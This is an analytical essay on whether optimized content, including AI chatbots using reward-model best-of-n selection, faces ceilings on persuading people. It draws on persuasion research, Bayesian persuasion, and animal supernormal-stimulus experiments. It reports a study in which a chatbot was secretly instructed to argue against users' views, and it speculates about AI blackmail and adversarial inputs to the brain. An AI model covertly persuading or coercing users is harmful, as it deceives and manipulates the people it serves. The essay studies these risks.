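# Are there ceilings on how strongly optimized content can capture human responses?

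## What a ceiling on response would be

Advertisers, app designers, makers of gambling machines and chatbot developers adjust what they show people to get more attention, money or agreement. A ceiling on response is the strongest response that any content could produce from the same audience through the same channel, such as a letter, a screen or a chat window. Better optimization will change little if ceilings exist and are close to what present content already achieves. If they are much higher, a capable enough optimizer, human or machine, could move people much further than anyone has yet.

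Suppose a charity emails an appeal to a long list of people. It writes a new draft, sends the old version to half the list and the new one to the other half, keeps whichever raises more money, and repeats the process. The tenth draft will probably help, but it is much less clear how much the thousandth would add.

The response here is the money given per recipient; in general it is whatever behaviour or opinion someone measures. Optimization is any procedure that changes the content to raise that measure. Exposure is whether, and how often, a person sees the content, so an email that nobody opens has no exposure, however well written it is.

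The charity's procedure is slow because every comparison requires a mailing. A language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, can converse and write drafts at almost no cost. Developers shape its behaviour through further training, called post-training. They can also replace the mailing list with a reward model, which predicts how well an output will score. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, a language model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study), and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method, called best-of-n selection, is the charity's procedure without the wait for responses.

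### Four response curves

A response curve shows how the size of a response changes as the content gets stronger or better optimized. The invented numbers below are the charity's gains over a plain, unoptimized letter, in cents per recipient.

| Drafts tested | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
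| Log-linear | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Levelling off | 3.8 | 8.0 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| Rising, then falling | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

On the steady curve, every draft adds a hundredth of a cent per recipient, so after a million drafts each recipient gives an extra $100. That is hard to believe, but a straight line can describe a short stretch of almost any curve. *Response Modeling*, a marketing teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, points out that a manager who trusts the line everywhere would conclude that they should spend either nothing or an unlimited amount.

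The log-linear curve adds 4 cents for each tenfold increase in drafts, so returns diminish quickly. The tenth draft adds about 0.18 cents and the thousandth about 0.0017. But the total never stops growing, so diminishing returns do not impose a ceiling. Pharmacologists face the same problem with drug doses. *Implementation of pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic strategies in early research phases* states that linear and log-linear models both assume a higher concentration will always bring a larger effect.

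The levelling row does have a ceiling, at 16 cents. It follows a formula that pharmacologists call the sigmoid Emax model:

E = Emax × C^γ / (C50^γ + C^γ)

Here E is the effect, C is the dose, Emax is the greatest possible effect, C50 is the dose that produces half of Emax, and γ (gamma) sets how steeply the effect rises with dose. The row uses an Emax of 16, a C50 of 100 drafts and a γ of 0.5. The fraction stays below one however large C becomes.

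In the last row, the response peaks and then drops, perhaps because an over-engineered appeal starts to annoy people. Lilien and colleagues call the turning point supersaturation. An optimizer that tests its drafts can return to the draft that got the strongest response, so in practice this curve has a ceiling too.

### Two curves that look the same

Between 10 and 1,000 drafts, the log-linear and levelling curves differ by at most 0.3 cents, so a charity that stopped at 1,000 could fit either curve to its results. The gain from the latest draft would not distinguish them either, since the thousandth draft adds about 0.0017 cents on one curve and 0.0015 on the other. The gap between the curves grows to 1.5 cents at 10,000 drafts and more than 8 cents at a million.

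The resemblance is general, though the invented numbers are convenient for showing it. *Application of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Drug Delivery* gives the rule of thumb that a drug's effect looks log-linear between 20 and 80 percent of its maximum. In the charity example, the response rises from 24 to 76 percent of its maximum between the tenth draft and the thousandth. For the same reason, Schoemaker, van Gerven and Cohen (1998) warn in *Estimating potency for the Emax-model without attaining maximal effects* that estimates of the maximum may be extremely imprecise unless the data show signs of reaching it.

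A worked example in the marketing note shows how easily a ceiling can result from the choice of formula. Eight regions receive between $0 and $14 of advertising per head, and sales range from 5 to 33 units per head. Lilien and colleagues fit a curve that levels off, which accounts for 99 percent of the variation and puts the maximum at 39.7 units, well above sales in any region. A straight line fitted to the same eight points has no maximum and still accounts for 96 percent of the variation.

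A ceiling is even harder to detect in real markets, because firms do not try every level of spending. Vakratsas, Feinberg and colleagues (2004), in *The Shape of Advertising Response Functions Revisited*, observe that advertisers settle into an effective range by early trial and error. They were concerned with the bottom of the response curve, where spending is too low to sell anything. Data are presumably just as scarce at the top if firms stop increasing spending once returns get thin.

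A claim of a ceiling usually needs some reason beyond the fitted line. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) fitted a log-linear curve to the persuasiveness of messages written by language models of different sizes, and inferred an "imminent ceiling". The curve alone does not imply a ceiling. They also argued that larger models seemed to persuade better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent, on-topic text, which the largest models already did every time. That is a reason to expect persuasiveness to level off, but only if nothing else makes a message more persuasive, and the researchers had not tried training the models to persuade.

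### How an experiment measures a response

People who give after reading an appeal might have given anyway. To account for this, a randomized experiment randomly assigns people either to receive the content (the treatment group) or not to receive it (the control group). With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average responses afterwards.

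Persuasion studies mostly measure people's agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. If the treatment group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 52, the effect is 6 percentage points. A rise in support from 40 to 44 percent of voters is an increase of 4 percentage points, or 10 percent. Some studies instead report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread.

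Control groups often do a task too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with a language model about a neutral, non-political subject, so the comparison separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of chatting.

Every estimate has a margin of error, which researchers usually give as a 95 percent confidence interval. This range is calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true value. If the charity's estimates were uncertain by 2 cents either way, it could test 10,000 drafts and still not know whether it was on the curve that stops or the one that continues.

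### Four reasons a curve can go flat

A ceiling effect occurs when people have little or no room left to move up the measuring scale. A person who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5, however good the argument. Careful researchers therefore choose topics on which opinion starts out moderate, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2024 and 2025, but this does not fully remove the problem. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable (at the 75th). The paper suggests that lack of room on the scale may be part of the explanation.

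When most people talk about a ceiling, they mean a limit in the person. Beyond some point, no words or images would shift that person's opinion or hold their interest any further. According to the 2025 paper, influential theories of communication suggest "hard psychological limits" to persuadability. Such limits are difficult to observe directly, because a flat response curve is evidence for one only after researchers have ruled out the other explanations.

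The channel can also limit response, and unlike a limit in the person, this limit changes when the channel does. A video feed can't occupy more than the 1,440 minutes in a day, and a written conversation carries only as many arguments as one side can type and the other can read. The 2026 experiments tested the typing limit by holding the AI to the pace of champion debaters, about 55 words every 92 seconds, when it normally sent 294 words almost instantly. At the slower pace, its 4-point lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

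Finally, the optimization method may have reached its limit. Best-of-n selection can only pick the best of what the model writes, so it gains little if all 12 replies are much alike. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be why their reward model helped leading commercial models less than it helped open-source ones. The charity would have the same problem if its copywriter had run out of ideas, and a different copywriter might make the curve rise again.

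Only the limits in the person and the channel are ceilings as defined at the outset. A response may keep growing after the scale used to measure it reaches its maximum, and a stronger response may exist even when the method can no longer find one.

### Averages and the most affected people

Nearly all of these curves are averages, and an average can stay flat while some people's responses keep rising. Suppose 100 people use a video app. After one update, 95 of them watch for 30 minutes a day and 5 watch for 120, which averages 34.5 minutes. After the next update, the 5 heavy users watch for 160 minutes and everyone else watches for 28, which averages 34.6. Anyone looking only at the average would conclude that the app had hit its ceiling, even though five people had each gained 40 minutes a day.

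Even if the other 95 had stayed at 30 minutes, the average would have risen by only 2 minutes, which a small experiment could easily miss.

Averaging also changes the shape of a curve. Proost, Eleveld and Struys (2020), in *Population Pharmacodynamic Modeling Using the Sigmoid Emax Model*, simulated patients who each responded to a drug very abruptly, but at different doses. The individual curves had a typical steepness of 30, while the averaged curve's was about 5. Something similar could happen with persuasion. If every reader has a sharp limit, but readers reach it at different points, the average response will rise gradually over a long range and may well look log-linear.

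People differ in how persuadable they are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the persuader's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation in people's scores on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. This relationship is modest, and it does not show whether a small group is far more persuadable than everyone else.

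People can also respond to the same content in opposite directions. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people saw repeated messages about climate change. Repetition made people who viewed scientific authority favourably more likely to support climate measures. Those who viewed it unfavourably found the repeated messages more tiring to read and became less likely to support the measures, so an average over both groups could show no effect.

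### Effect per exposure and total effect

Most persuasion experiments show people the content and pay them to attend to it, but outside the laboratory someone has to get it to them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, and note that research on language models has concentrated on the second.

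Economists have a formula that connects the two. In the version that *Blameocracy* (2025) uses, leaving aside a correction for reach, the persuasion rate is

f = (y_t − y_c) / (e_t − e_c) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

where y_t and y_c are the shares of the treated and untreated groups who take the desired action, e_t and e_c are the shares exposed to the message, and y_0 is the share who would have acted without any message. Say a campaign lifts support from 40 to 43 percent, and only half of the people it aimed at ever saw it. The total effect is 3 points. Dividing by one half gives 6 points per person exposed. But 40 percent agreed already, so the campaign won over 6 of every 60 people it could have won, a persuasion rate of 10 percent. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) describes this last step as removing cases of "preaching to the converted".

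The two kinds of effect can differ greatly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, 40 percent of them never had a conversation that mentioned it. The treatment effect was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Lack of exposure explains only a little of that gap. If the instructions affected only the 60 percent who did have such a conversation, the effect on them was about 0.057, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Their exposure was mostly a few passing remarks over eight weeks, a much weaker dose than a whole conversation on the subject.

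Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that exposure is usually the larger factor in public life. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Even if the effect of each exposure had a ceiling, the total effect could therefore still grow a lot by reaching more people or reaching them more often. A small total effect in the field is also weak evidence of such a ceiling, because the audience may have barely seen the content.

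## Theoretical arguments for and against a limit

Fitted curves can rarely establish a ceiling, so people have also tried to work out from first principles whether one should exist. The most precise of these arguments comes from economics and starts from the assumption that the audience makes no mistakes.

### A perfectly rational audience

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how much a persuader can influence someone who follows Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In their example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible, guilty or not, and chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly.

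With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a deliberately imprecise test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 defendants are guilty and convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent and go free. The judge convicts twice as many people as are guilty, despite understanding exactly how the test works.

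No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions. Averaged over all defendants, the judge's belief in guilt after the investigation must equal the belief before it (the prior), which was 30 percent. The blurred test meets this condition, because 60 percent of defendants end at a belief of 50 percent and 40 percent end at zero. Every conviction needs a belief of at least 50 percent, so if the judge convicts a share q of defendants, the average belief is at least 0.5 × q. That average is 0.3, so q can be at most 0.6. In general, when the prior is too low for the person to act already,

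largest share persuaded = prior belief / belief needed to act

This is a true ceiling, and for drastic acts it is very low. Suppose people would act only if they were 95 percent sure of a claim they now consider 1 percent likely. The best possible persuader could get about 1.05 percent of them to act. Sending more messages would not help, because people's beliefs after the last message must still average 1 percent.

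The rule limits how often persuasion works, but not how far it can move one person's belief. Real proof can take a listener from 1 percent confidence in a claim to certainty, but that listener would have put the chance of seeing such proof at 1 percent or less.

Lying does not let a persuader exceed the limit either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader does at least as well under the honest-reporting rule as in any other communication game with the same rational audience, since listeners who know that a persuader can lie discount what they hear. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyzes an intermediate case, in which the persuader can sometimes replace an official report and the audience cannot tell when.

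Real audiences violate the assumptions in several ways, and most of them raise the ceiling. The biggest is probably that people don't know how the evidence they see was selected. If the judge assumed the test was perfect, the prosecutor could switch from the blurred test to one that incriminates everybody and win all 100 cases.

People can also start from the wrong prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, extends the model to persuaders and audiences with different priors. If 60 of every 100 defendants are guilty but the judge believes only 30 are, the blurred test incriminates all 60 guilty defendants and three sevenths of the 40 innocent ones, about 17. The judge therefore convicts about 77 defendants, compared with the 60 the judge would have predicted.

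An argument that raises a possibility the listener has never considered isn't bound by the requirement that updated beliefs average out to the prior, because the listener had no prior for it. An online discussion of persuasive AI, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, includes the objection that listing every possible state of the world is practically impossible in most cases.

Some departures from the model make persuasion harder. Robertson reworked the example with a judge who minds losses more than equal gains, and found that a prosecutor who underestimates this loss aversion cannot persuade the judge at all. The model also covers only information, which Kamenica (2019) separates from incentives such as payments and threats, so the ceiling does not apply to bribery or blackmail.

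If people behaved like the judge and had accurate priors, advocacy across many topics would leave average opinion where it started, because listeners would allow for one-sidedness. Persuasion experiments usually find that opinion moves towards the persuader. This could be because the persuaders had better evidence than their listeners expected, which should move a rational audience, or because listeners discount one-sided arguments too little. I know of no reason to think that most people discount them as the judge does.

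### Searching for the best message

A different calculation ignores the audience's reasoning and asks how much a search through many messages should gain. Suppose a program writes n candidate messages whose quality, meaning their effect on the audience, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). The best candidate should beat the average one by roughly

gain ≈ σ × √(2 ln n)

where σ is the standard deviation of quality across messages and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula runs high. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend abandoning it unless n is "fantastically large". The table sets it beside the expected values, in standard deviations. The last column is for a search that has to rely on an imperfect prediction of quality.

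| Candidates | Expected gain | √(2 ln n) | Gain when predictions correlate 0.5 with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.23 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 2.43 |

The expected gains for 12 and 20 candidates come from the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The expected gain for 1,000 comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, and the one for a million comes from DasGupta and colleagues.

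Returns diminish fast. Going from a thousand candidates to a million adds 1.62 standard deviations, about as much as the first 12 candidates did. If messages differ in their effect by a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, searching through a million gains less than 5 points over an average message. Grossmann calculates that the best of 1,000 draws will fall between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above average in 95 percent of cases, so luck can matter about as much as a tenfold increase in candidates.

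Still, the gain never stops growing, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. Nobody has checked whether the assumption of a normal distribution holds for one-in-a-million messages.

The calculations so far assume that the program can identify the best candidate. In practice, it chooses using a prediction of quality, such as a reward model's score. If predictions and quality are jointly normal, the expected gain equals the gain with a perfect predictor multiplied by the correlation between predictions and quality. At a correlation of 0.5, choosing from a million candidates yields an expected gain of 2.43 standard deviations, which a perfect predictor would achieve with about 80. Improving the predictor can therefore increase the gain far more than searching longer.

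An imperfect predictor also makes the winner look better than it is. Companies meet this problem in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product the way the charity compared its letters. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes the winners as a mixture of good features and features that tested well by luck. In one of its examples, with normally distributed quality, a measured improvement of 0.10 percent corresponds to an expected true improvement of about 0.04 percent.

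If the predictor occasionally makes enormous errors and quality itself varies only modestly, the top-scoring message in a very long search will usually be one that the predictor greatly overrated. The true gain then falls back towards zero as the search gets longer, even though the scores keep rising.

The gains above assume that every candidate comes from the same pool. A program could instead write 12 messages, keep the best, write 12 variations on it, and repeat. Ten such rounds use 120 candidates. Drawing that many from one pool would gain 2.57 standard deviations, while the ten rounds would gain 16.3 if each new batch is centred on the last winner and varies as widely as the first. That assumption is generous, since a good message is presumably harder to improve than a mediocre one. But the slow growth in the table results from one method of searching, so we can't infer the limit in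 the person from it.

### When a few messages are far better than the rest

Quality might not follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. If its distribution is heavy-tailed, the chance of exceeding a high value x falls only in proportion to x^−α, where a smaller α means more extreme outliers. The quality of the best of n candidates then grows roughly as n^(1/α).

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, estimated α from 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with an average of about 20 million users each. The typical change hardly affected their main measure, the share of searches on which users found what they wanted. The largest measured improvement was 1.525 percent, which is 24 standard deviations above the mean. If the effects followed a normal distribution, the largest of 1,466 should be only about 3.4 standard deviations above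 it. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter's account of this research, quotes the finding that the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of the gains.

For the main measure, the 2019 paper uses an α of about 1.3. At that value, a thousand times as many candidates would make the best one about 200 times better. Under a normal distribution, going from a thousand candidates to a million makes the best one only 1.5 times better. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) concludes that when tails are very fat, a company should try many ideas in small tests instead of a few ideas in big ones.

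If persuasive messages were distributed like this, a flat curve over the first few hundred drafts would be very weak evidence about what a longer search might find. But there are reasons to doubt that they are. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings, and redesigning a search page is very different from writing an argument. Even on Bing, the two measures of long-run engagement had an α of about 4. At that value, a search a thousand times longer makes the best candidate less than 6 times better. Those estimates are uncertain because hardly any of the changes had a detectable effect on long-run engagement.

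A heavy tail must also end somewhere, because users can't find what they want on more than 100 percent of their searches. The largest gain in the data was far bigger than the others, but it was only 1.5 percent.

### Evolved defences

In 2010 the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues gave the name epistemic vigilance to the habits of mind that protect people from being misinformed. They argue that communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers, because people would stop listening if it harmed them. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who judge whether a speaker is competent and honest, and who check new claims against what they already believe. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier uses this argument to explain why so much propaganda and advertising fails. He also argues that people who can't evaluate a message properly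 tend to reject it, so confusing or exhausting them is a poor way to change their minds.

Vigilance is a good reason to expect some resistance to persuasion, but it doesn't establish how much. These defences evolved against human speakers, and some of the cues people rely on may mislead them about machines. For example, a careful 600-word answer from a stranger is some evidence of goodwill because it took effort to write, but a language model can produce the same answer with almost no effort. People also have to be open to good arguments to gain anything from listening, so a persuader with many plausible claims that are hard to check may still overcome their vigilance.

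Some people take the evolutionary argument further and claim that humans should by now be nearly as persuasive as anyone could be. They reason that our ancestors gained allies, mates and status by persuading others, so selection must have acted on this ability for a very long time.

It is reasonable to think that evolution favored persuasive speakers, but this does not show that human persuasion is near a ceiling, just as a long history of running from danger has not made humans as fast as horses. Selection only rewards being better than one's rivals, and listeners were evolving too. It also had to work with one brain and one voice per speaker.

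The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count against the strong version, because AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. But its lead over debaters who had practised against it depended on its typing speed, so skilled humans may be close to the limit on how persuasive each word can be while still well short of the limit for a whole conversation.

Sceptics in the online debate about AI persuasion also cite the track record of human persuaders. Famous politicians tend to rise once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and nobody seems able to do it repeatedly in different countries. Salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts. On this view, human reactions are so noisy that persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses, which leaves very little room for skill, than to chess, which leaves a lot.

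But besides limiting what skill can achieve, noise makes it hard to tell which techniques work. A politician has only a handful of elections to learn from, while a company that runs millions of conversations can average out the noise and find small advantages that no individual would notice.

### Ten words

The economist Bryan Caplan has said that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. The general claim is that intelligence can't make up for a narrow channel. Similarly, a superb chess program will still lose to a mediocre player if it has to start with half its pieces.

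The channel offers many choices, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word strings, though nearly all are gibberish. Short messages can also have large effects. "The building is on fire" will empty an office, and a parent who hears that their child is in hospital will leave work at once. These messages are powerful because they report something that the listener already cares about and finds believable. In Caplan's example, no fact that fits into ten words would give most people a reason to die, and a listener would doubt any that seemed to.

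Caplan's argument supports his conclusion about ten words from a stranger, but it gets weaker as the amount of communication grows. It doesn't cover someone who talks to the same chatbot every day for a year, which gives the chatbot time to learn what they care about, earn their trust and influence what they believe.

People who argue about "superpersuasion", meaning persuasion far beyond what humans can do, often have different abilities in mind. One proposed ladder separates them.

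| Level | What the AI could do | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Persuade on some subjects, less well than a friend or a good salesperson | People know it is a program and can close the window |
| Ordinary human | Match a friend who wants something, or the best salesperson at a car dealership | Humans often persuade by offering money, company or status |
| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history | Those people may owe their success to circumstances |
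| Beyond any human | Tailor a leader's appeal to each of many people, or get someone to do things they normally never would | Tailoring may add little, and hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| Arbitrary control | Trigger any action the body can perform | Brains may be too chaotic to predict, and text carries too little into them |

The ladder's author would be surprised by anything beyond mass persuasion tailored to each person. That seems a sensible place to start doubting, because the lower levels only require an AI to do what some human has done, while arbitrary control has no precedent.

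Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Some people include blackmail, bribery and deception, which makes superhuman persuasion much more plausible, since an AI could search everyone's secrets for something to threaten them with. Others count only talk. A ceiling on the power of words would not limit persuasion in the broader sense.

### Reasons to expect room above the best humans

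Cult leaders, politicians and salespeople each have a startling effect on some listeners. An AI that could imitate all of them, and pick the right one for each listener, should do better than any one of them.

How much an AI gains by imitating many persuaders instead of one depends on whether they succeed with the same people. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 20 percent of a population. If their successes are independent, at least one of the ten would work on 89 percent of people. If all ten win over the same suggestible people, the total is still 20 percent. The AI also has to know which persuader to imitate for each person, because choosing at random would win over 20 percent in either case.

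Tailored messages raise the same issue on a smaller scale. If the average effects of 12 messages vary with a standard deviation of 1, sending everyone the best one gains 1.63. If each message's effect also varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around its average, choosing the best message for each person would gain 1.82, only 12 percent more. If the personal differences were as large as the differences between messages, the improvement would be 41 percent. Both percentages assume perfect knowledge of each person. Sceptics suspect that about a hundred types of people cover most of the variation, and advertisers already divide their audiences into groups.

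Another reply is that people's preferences can be inconsistent. Say someone prefers coffee to juice, juice to tea and tea to coffee, and will pay 10 cents to swap a drink for one they like better. Starting with tea, they pay to swap it for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again. They have the drink they started with and are 30 cents poorer. Nobody told them anything new, so the ceiling for a rational audience doesn't protect them. In theory the cycle could go on until their money ran out, but most people would notice after a round or two. The trick also only moves them around a loop that was already in their preferences, so it can't make them do whatever the persuader likes.

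The most radical argument against a limit comes from artificial neural networks. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network that had labelled it correctly now confidently mislabels it. These altered images are called adversarial examples. If brains are networks of a similar kind, some sights, sounds or sentences might have effects far out of proportion to their meaning.

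Even if such inputs exist, someone has to find them. Researchers usually find them by reading a network's internal connections or by testing a huge number of variations of an input on it. Nobody can read a living person's connections that way, and a person remembers earlier attempts and gets tired of them. An attacker could search against a computer model of the person instead, since inputs that fool one network often fool another. The model's accuracy would then limit the attack, just as an imperfect predictor limits a search for the best message. Experimenters have already tried adversarial images on people, so this argument can be tested by experiment, at least for vision.

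## Animal experiments with exaggerated signals

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial signal that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. Biologists were fooling birds with painted sticks and plaster eggs decades before anyone altered an image to fool a neural network. Animal experiments are useful for looking for ceilings because an experimenter can exaggerate one feature at a time, far beyond anything in nature, and count the animal's responses.

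### Gull chicks and a striped rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported experiments in which they showed chicks model heads and changed one feature after another. The chicks pecked most at an object that hardly looked like a gull, a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip.

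Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this result statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a closely related species on an island in the Bristol Channel. The chicks in the three experiments below hatched in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent. Each chick saw one model at a time, and the figures are average numbers of pecks in 30 seconds.

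| What the chicks saw | Chicks | Ordinary cardboard head | Striped red rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rod, and heads from the side and from below | 31 | 17.1 | 21.7 |
| The rod, and heads with one of its features | 22 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| The rod, and heads with three of its features | 22 | 20.1 | 22.0 |

The rod's lead ranged from 9 percent, which could be chance, to about 100 percent. Nearly all of that variation came from how much the chicks pecked at the ordinary head. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks in the last experiment pecked more at everything because five of their six models had at least three of the rod's features. The ordinary head was also a flat cut-out, so the experiments don't measure how far the rod would beat a live parent.

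White stripes and red color raised the ordinary head's score much more than changes to the bill's shape did. The stripes added 6.7 pecks and a red bill added 3.5, while doubling the bill's length added 0.6 and making it thin added 0.1. These gains total about 11 pecks, and the complete rod scored 10.5 more than the head, so the features' effects seem to be additive.

The effects of the features did not keep adding up. In the last experiment, a head that was long, red and striped but not thin drew 22.3 pecks, as many as the rod with all four features. Ross-Smith concludes that chicks reach their maximum stimulation once enough features are present. But the maximum might also be a limit on how fast a day-old chick can peck. Older chicks pecked faster at the rod, probably in part because they had better coordination. If pecking speed set the limit, an even more attractive object would have drawn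 the same number of pecks.

Exaggerating a single feature could also weaken the response. In tests with 54 chicks taken from nests, a rod 1 mm thick drew 13.3 pecks, rods of 3 and 4.5 mm drew 18.6, and a 12 mm rod drew 15.7. Stripes along the whole rod were no more attractive overall than three stripes at the end. Someone optimizing thickness and stripes would have stopped finding improvements after a few tries.

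The size of the effect depended heavily on how Ross-Smith measured it. When ten chicks could choose between a plain red strip and one with three stripes, they pecked the striped one 16.3 times and the plain one 1.4 times. When chicks saw models singly, a long, thin, red head without stripes still drew 14.1 pecks, compared with 22.0 for the rod. A stimulus that draws a slightly stronger response on its own can be chosen almost every time when it is shown beside a weaker one.

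It is still unclear why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill as a crouching chick would see it from below, but a model of that view drew only 16.2 pecks, no more than a model of the side view. Ross-Smith suspects that the rod looks like food, since young chicks eat reddish, segmented worms. In an earlier study, chicks called to model heads but were mostly silent towards rods, even while pecking them hard. If Ross-Smith is right, the rod partly triggers a different response and is not just an exaggerated parent. The experiments could not rule out a third possibility, that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

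### Tinbergen's missing correction

In an earlier experiment, Tinbergen showed herring gull chicks cardboard heads with yellow bills and spots of various colours. In the data he published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at black spots than at red ones, although people often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

Tinbergen later blamed the experiment's design. The chicks had seen the red model more often than any other, which he thought had reduced their interest in it, so he adjusted the figures. Later accounts left out this adjustment and described an experiment that Tinbergen never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often.

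The original data stayed in Leiden when Tinbergen moved to Oxford, and eventually reached the biologist Carel ten Cate. Ten Cate wrote an essay tracing how each retelling moved further from the data. Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate, reproduces the essay's summary.

In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) then ran both versions with replicas of the original models. Red was not the favourite when chicks saw it more often than the other colours. When all the models appeared equally often, red came first and the ranking of the others stayed the same. This matched Tinbergen's guess, which he had reported as an experimental result.

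The replication concerned the colour of the spot, so it neither supports nor undermines the finding about the striped rod. It does show that the response to a strong signal can quickly weaken with repetition, which is called habituation. Here, habituation was enough to eliminate the best model's lead. Ross-Smith saw a milder decline even though each chick was shown each model only once, and suspected that the chicks were getting used to the test surroundings.

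### Eggs and butterflies at the extremes

Herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese respond more strongly to some artificial eggs than to their own. Tinbergen and his students found that most birds preferred dummy eggs that were larger, more strongly coloured and more boldly marked than real ones. Some small songbirds chose dummies so big that they kept sliding off, so their behaviour reached a physical limit before their preference for larger eggs reached one.

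The results for brightness were more mixed. In choice tests by Baerends and Drent, herring gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two grey eggs on the rim of the nest. But Ghirlanda and Enquist note in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that the gulls did not reliably prefer a white egg, the lightest of all, to darker ones.

The clearest test of an extreme signal used butterflies. Male silver-washed fritillaries pursue fluttering orange females. In a long series of experiments published in German in 1958, Magnus mounted models on a machine in the field and varied how fast they fluttered. Males always preferred the faster flutter, up to the machine's maximum of 40 cycles per second. Freeman (1998) describes the experiments in English in *Butterflies as Signal Receivers*.

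Magnus found no limit to the response with his first machine, but he found one with a second that spun the model around its axis. Males found the model increasingly attractive up to 50 revolutions per second, and above that speed they were not attracted at all. Magnus assumed that they had reached their flicker fusion frequency, the rate at which an eye can no longer separate flashes and sees a steady image. Skippers, another family of butterflies, kept flying at the model even when it spun very fast, and many died when they hit the apparatus.

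So the fritillary's response had a ceiling, which seems to have come from the eye. As far as Magnus could measure, the attraction was still growing when the butterflies could no longer see the flicker. Larger models were also more attractive than smaller ones, but removing the black markings made no difference, and making them denser and coarser made the model less attractive.

### Hanson's pigeons and the peak shift

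All of these animals responded to things their ancestors had never met. Psychologists have found a similar effect in learned behaviour, where they can control what the animal has experienced.

A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a light of one colour will also peck at other colours, but less the more they differ from the first. A plot of its pecking against colour, called a generalization gradient, is a hill with its peak at the trained colour. Hanson showed in 1959 that the peak moves if the pigeon then learns that a second, nearby colour brings no food. In this effect, called peak shift, the pigeon pecks most at a colour it was never trained on, slightly beyond the rewarded colour and away from the unrewarded one.

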